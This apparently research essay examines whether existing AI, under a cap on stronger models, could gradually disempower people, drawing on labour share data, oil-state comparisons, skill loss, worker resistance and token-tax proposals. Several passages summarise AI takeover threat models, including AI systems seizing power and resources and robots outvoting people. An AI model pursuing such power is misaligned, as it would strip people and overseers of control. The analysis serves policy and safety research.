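Disempowerment could happen slowly. In the third quarter of 2026 the labour share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that rate, a share of 60% would fall to 51% in about 10 years and to 33% in about 37. A halt lasting decades would leave time for either fall, though these data do not show how much of the recent decline AI has caused.

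A falling labour share can disempower workers in relative terms without making them poorer in absolute terms. If output doubled from 100 to 200 while the labour share fell from 60% to 33%, total wages would rise by 10%, from 60 to 66. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages even as the labour share declined, though it could cut wages in some industries and would increase inequality.

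Averages also don't show which workers lose income. If a quarter of white-collar pay disappeared because a quarter of the jobs did, about 18 million Americans would be out of work. They might lose most of their economic influence even if the average worker got a raise. This example assumes that none of them find other jobs, but some would. If all of them found work at half their old pay, the labour share would fall only to about 55.5%.

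### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state's government gets most of its income from sources such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

A simple tax example shows how far automation would have to go before a rich country resembled one. Suppose the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits, and total output is $100.

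| White-collar pay lost | Labour share | Tax raised | Part of the tax that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $24.00 | 75% |
| A quarter | 51% | $22.65 | 68% |
| Three quarters | 33% | $19.95 | 50% |
| All | 24% | $18.60 | 39% |
| All, and most other pay too | 5% | $15.75 | 10% |

Oil has often provided around nine tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue. For the government in the example to depend as little on wages as Kuwait's does, the labour share would have to fall to about 5%, far below the 24% that would remain if all white-collar pay disappeared. Well before that, with three quarters of white-collar pay gone, the government would collect 17% less tax while supporting tens of millions of people without work.

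Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In a 2001 study of 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income. In a 2011 study that followed countries back to 1800, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that a country did not generally become less democratic as its oil income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect does appear in the same data from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. Oil seems to help dictators stay in power more than it destroys established democracies such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and still is.

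This is fairly reassuring for countries that are already democratic when AI starts to replace their workers, but less so for people in autocracies, whose rulers might never need to share power.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the same comparison in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, but write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi citizens better illustrate relative disempowerment, because they are much richer than most people in the world but cannot vote out their government.

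AI profits also differ from oil revenue in two ways. Most oil states own their oil, whereas private companies own the leading AI models, so a government that lived on taxes from AI would depend on those companies. And every oil state still needs people to serve as police and soldiers, so these studies of oil cannot show what happens to a government that doesn't need people for those jobs.

### Why it may take stronger AI

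In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what would follow for people if AI systems became very powerful. He distinguishes power over someone from the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more, but the patients can do more too. AI could likewise become far more capable without anyone losing power.

Bales considers three ways people might lose it anyway. AI could control them illegitimately, prevent them from building good lives, or take away humanity's say in where civilisation goes. He finds that the most radical versions require extremely strong assumptions about AI. The systems would need goals so long-term and vast in scale that more resources would always help, and the ability to take them. An agent whose only goal is to settle today's insurance claims has no use for most of the world's land and energy. Bales thinks the arguments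 for expecting such AI are speculative.

He is writing about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He sets aside the possibility that widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment. He also grants that many systems with modest goals could together use up what people need. His argument therefore supports the view that absolute disempowerment requires much stronger AI, but it provides little evidence about relative disempowerment.

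Existing AI would also leave people in charge of several important things, including physical work. About 44% of American jobs are in mainly physical occupations such as transport, cooking, building, cleaning and personal care, and robots can rarely do them cheaply. A city would still have to negotiate with striking drivers and electricians. But office automation would weaken these workers' bargaining power. If 18 million former office workers looked for physical jobs, they would add about a quarter to the 68 million people already doing them, and employers could offer less.

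People also own the companies, so every dollar that wages lose in the example goes to human shareholders, and influence moves from many people to fewer. That would be a serious loss for most of the population, but AI would not have taken control of the economy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which owners and voters lose out too. Robots become legal persons, earn and spend most of the money, and outnumber people as voters. This requires robots that can do almost any job and legislatures that give them rights. A government could refuse to give robots those rights however capable its AI was.

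Arbel and colleagues defend their proposal for AI-run companies by arguing that people would keep their votes even if their wages fell. They say people could still elect representatives and regulate AI, and governments could tax the gains and give the money to those who had lost their jobs. This works as long as elections still determine what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Governments also still depend on soldiers and police to use force. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so a ruler takes a risk by mistreating their families. Existing models could weaken this protection without replacing any soldiers, because they can read far more private messages than any secret police could. A government might then arrest a protest's organisers before a crowd gathered, but it would still need officers willing to make the arrests.

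Scher and colleagues consider rapid automation, mass surveillance and AI-supported police states, and conclude that "humanity can probably survive them". They contrast these dangers with AI that could permanently disempower humanity, which their treaty is meant to prevent. They were thinking of future AI much more powerful than today's, so their judgement applies even more strongly to existing models. But they state this judgement in one sentence without arguing for it, and people can survive a loss of influence without regaining it.

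### Why existing AI may be enough

Organisations may have to delegate even if they would rather not. In the earlier example, an insurer paid a clerk $20 to decide a claim and could have AI do it for $1. With a million claims a year, keeping the clerks costs an extra $19 million. If customers choose the cheapest policy and bear most of the harm from wrong decisions, an insurer that keeps its clerks loses business even if the AI decides claims no better than they do.

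Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure between states, since a government that insists on human officials and planners may fall behind a rival that does not. A cap would ease some of this pressure by stopping rivals from training stronger models, but a rival could still gain an advantage by handing more work to the models everyone already had.

Lost skills are slow to rebuild. Suppose a clerk needs two years to learn the job and each experienced clerk can train one beginner at a time. The number of experienced clerks can then at most double every two years.

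| Experienced clerks left | Time to get back to about 100 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 years |
| 12 | 6 years |
| 1 | 13 years |
| 0 | Nobody is left to teach |

An insurer that kept a dozen clerks could rebuild its office within one or two election cycles. One that kept none would have to relearn the job from old files, which its AI may have written. Companies are most likely to end up with no clerks if they stop hiring beginners. Young people may also stop training for the job because they expect AI to take it over, even if the AI turns out to be worse than they thought.

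People could also lose influence over the economy, the state and culture together, even if AI doesn't do most of the country's work. Suppose the 18 million people who lost their jobs live on benefits that the government pays for by taxing AI companies. The government could threaten to cut their benefits, and it would itself depend on tax from companies that could threaten to leave. Voters deciding whether the companies should pay more tax might ask a chatbot that one of those companies runs.

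Kulveit and colleagues call the first step "shifting the burden." Redistribution solves the economic problem but makes people rely more on the state just as the state has less and less reason to serve them. Their example of influence spreading between systems is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

Doctors, courts and voters eventually restricted smoking in many countries while tobacco companies were still rich. Connections between the economy, the state and culture can therefore restore people's influence as well as weaken it.

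### Resistance and conflict

Jedlička makes this one of his main criticisms. In the scenarios he examines, each problem makes the others worse, and he finds almost nothing that counteracts them. He thinks the scenarios treat people as onlookers as society slides towards disaster, although people threatened by new technology have repeatedly organised against it.

His examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios may use it. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

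He also expects the effects to vary by country. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over companies, so the same models could displace people at very different rates. This makes a worldwide loss of influence less likely, because people in one country could see what had gone wrong in another.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, but they expect governments with advanced AI to predict and prevent them. That would require AI strong enough to do both, and a cap might rule out such AI. If resistance works against existing models and fails only against much better ones, Jedlička's argument supports the view that a cap would protect people.

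His historical examples are less encouraging, though, because the machines stayed. Irwin and colleagues describe Engels' Pause, the period from 1790 to 1830 when output per British worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. British workers later gained higher wages, trade unions and the vote, but employers still needed them in the factories. The Hollywood writers also had bargaining power because studios needed their scripts. A strike by claims clerks whose insurer could already do without them would achieve little. Office workers would have to resist early, while employers still depended on them, or act through elections, since they would keep their votes even if they lost their jobs.

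Jedlička does not predict that resistance will succeed. He writes that governments could suppress it, which might entrench the existing order for decades, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently.

### Whether people could take back what they handed over

Sienicki and Sienicki consider humanity permanently disempowered only if it loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and permanently loses every realistic way of regaining that influence. To avoid this, people need to be able to challenge decisions and change who or what makes them, but they do not need to supervise every decision or understand every system.

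By this standard, a long loss is not necessarily permanent. Engels' Pause lasted 40 years, longer than many working lives, but it ended. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove recovery is impossible. They also do not think the risks of relying on limited AI show that existing systems could permanently disempower humanity.

Formal power to reverse a decision is not enough either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may have the authority to shut down its AI but no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it. A benefits agency in this position would have to stop payments to obey a court order to stop using AI. The minister, judges and voters would therefore keep their formal rights but be unable to exercise them safely.

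Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal could be reversed because courts, journalists and parliaments still worked without the software. Reversing them would have been much harder if those institutions had relied on the same models. With existing AI, an agency, the tribunal that hears appeals against it and the newspaper that investigates it could all use one model to read documents. If the model misinterpreted a rule, all three might make the same mistake, and the claimant would have no recourse.

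An agency could test whether it can still go back to deciding cases without AI. For a month each year, it might have people decide a random tenth of cases unaided, and measure how long they take and how many of their decisions are overturned on appeal. If the staff could no longer do the work, the agency would find out before it had to rely on them.

### Whether a world with a cap could also limit delegation

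Governments able to enforce a cap would already know where most AI chips were and what the chips were being used for. They could use the same monitoring system to tax or ration AI use. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on model use that computing providers would collect for the government. The providers would count tokens, apply standard rates where they could not count them, and inspect how the models were operating if both methods failed.

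A modest tax would barely affect delegation. A 10% tax would raise the cost of the insurer's decision from $1 to $1.10, still far less than the clerk's $20. The tax would have to reach 1,900% to remove the difference. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment, so the insurer might pay no tax on its claims software. The tax could still raise money from consumers' use of AI, but a government that came to rely on that money would become slightly more like an oil state.

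Limits on use would be harder to enforce than limits on training, because millions of organisations can delegate work to AI but few can attempt a large training run, which needs thousands of chips in one place. Under the draft treaty, anyone could keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, those chips could supply the work of about 230 people. That estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a medium-sized insurer could run its claims office on unmonitored chips.

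Governments would also have less reason to agree to limits on delegation than to a training cap. Fear of extinction gives the United States and China a common interest in stopping a stronger model, but each could hope to gain from automating its own offices faster than the other. Scher and colleagues left existing models in use partly to make their treaty attractive, and strict limits on delegation would remove that attraction. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries that dominate AI could block even a tax.

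On the other hand, agreeing on a cap would show that people can see a danger from AI and act together before it arrives. Jedlička calls such a moment a "social singularity", when expectations about AI change society enough to redirect AI. Governments and voters might then be more willing to regulate the use of AI as well, or they might decide that the cap had dealt with the danger.

Lawmakers can protect the decisions that matter most without limiting all delegation or monitoring chips. They can require a human judge in a trial, a doctor who has read the file before an insurer refuses treatment, or enough trained officials to keep paying benefits when the software is off. Ordinary inspectors can check compliance, and one country can adopt these rules without waiting for a treaty. The rules would raise costs, so the companies and agencies subject to them would have a reason to weaken them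 throughout a long halt.
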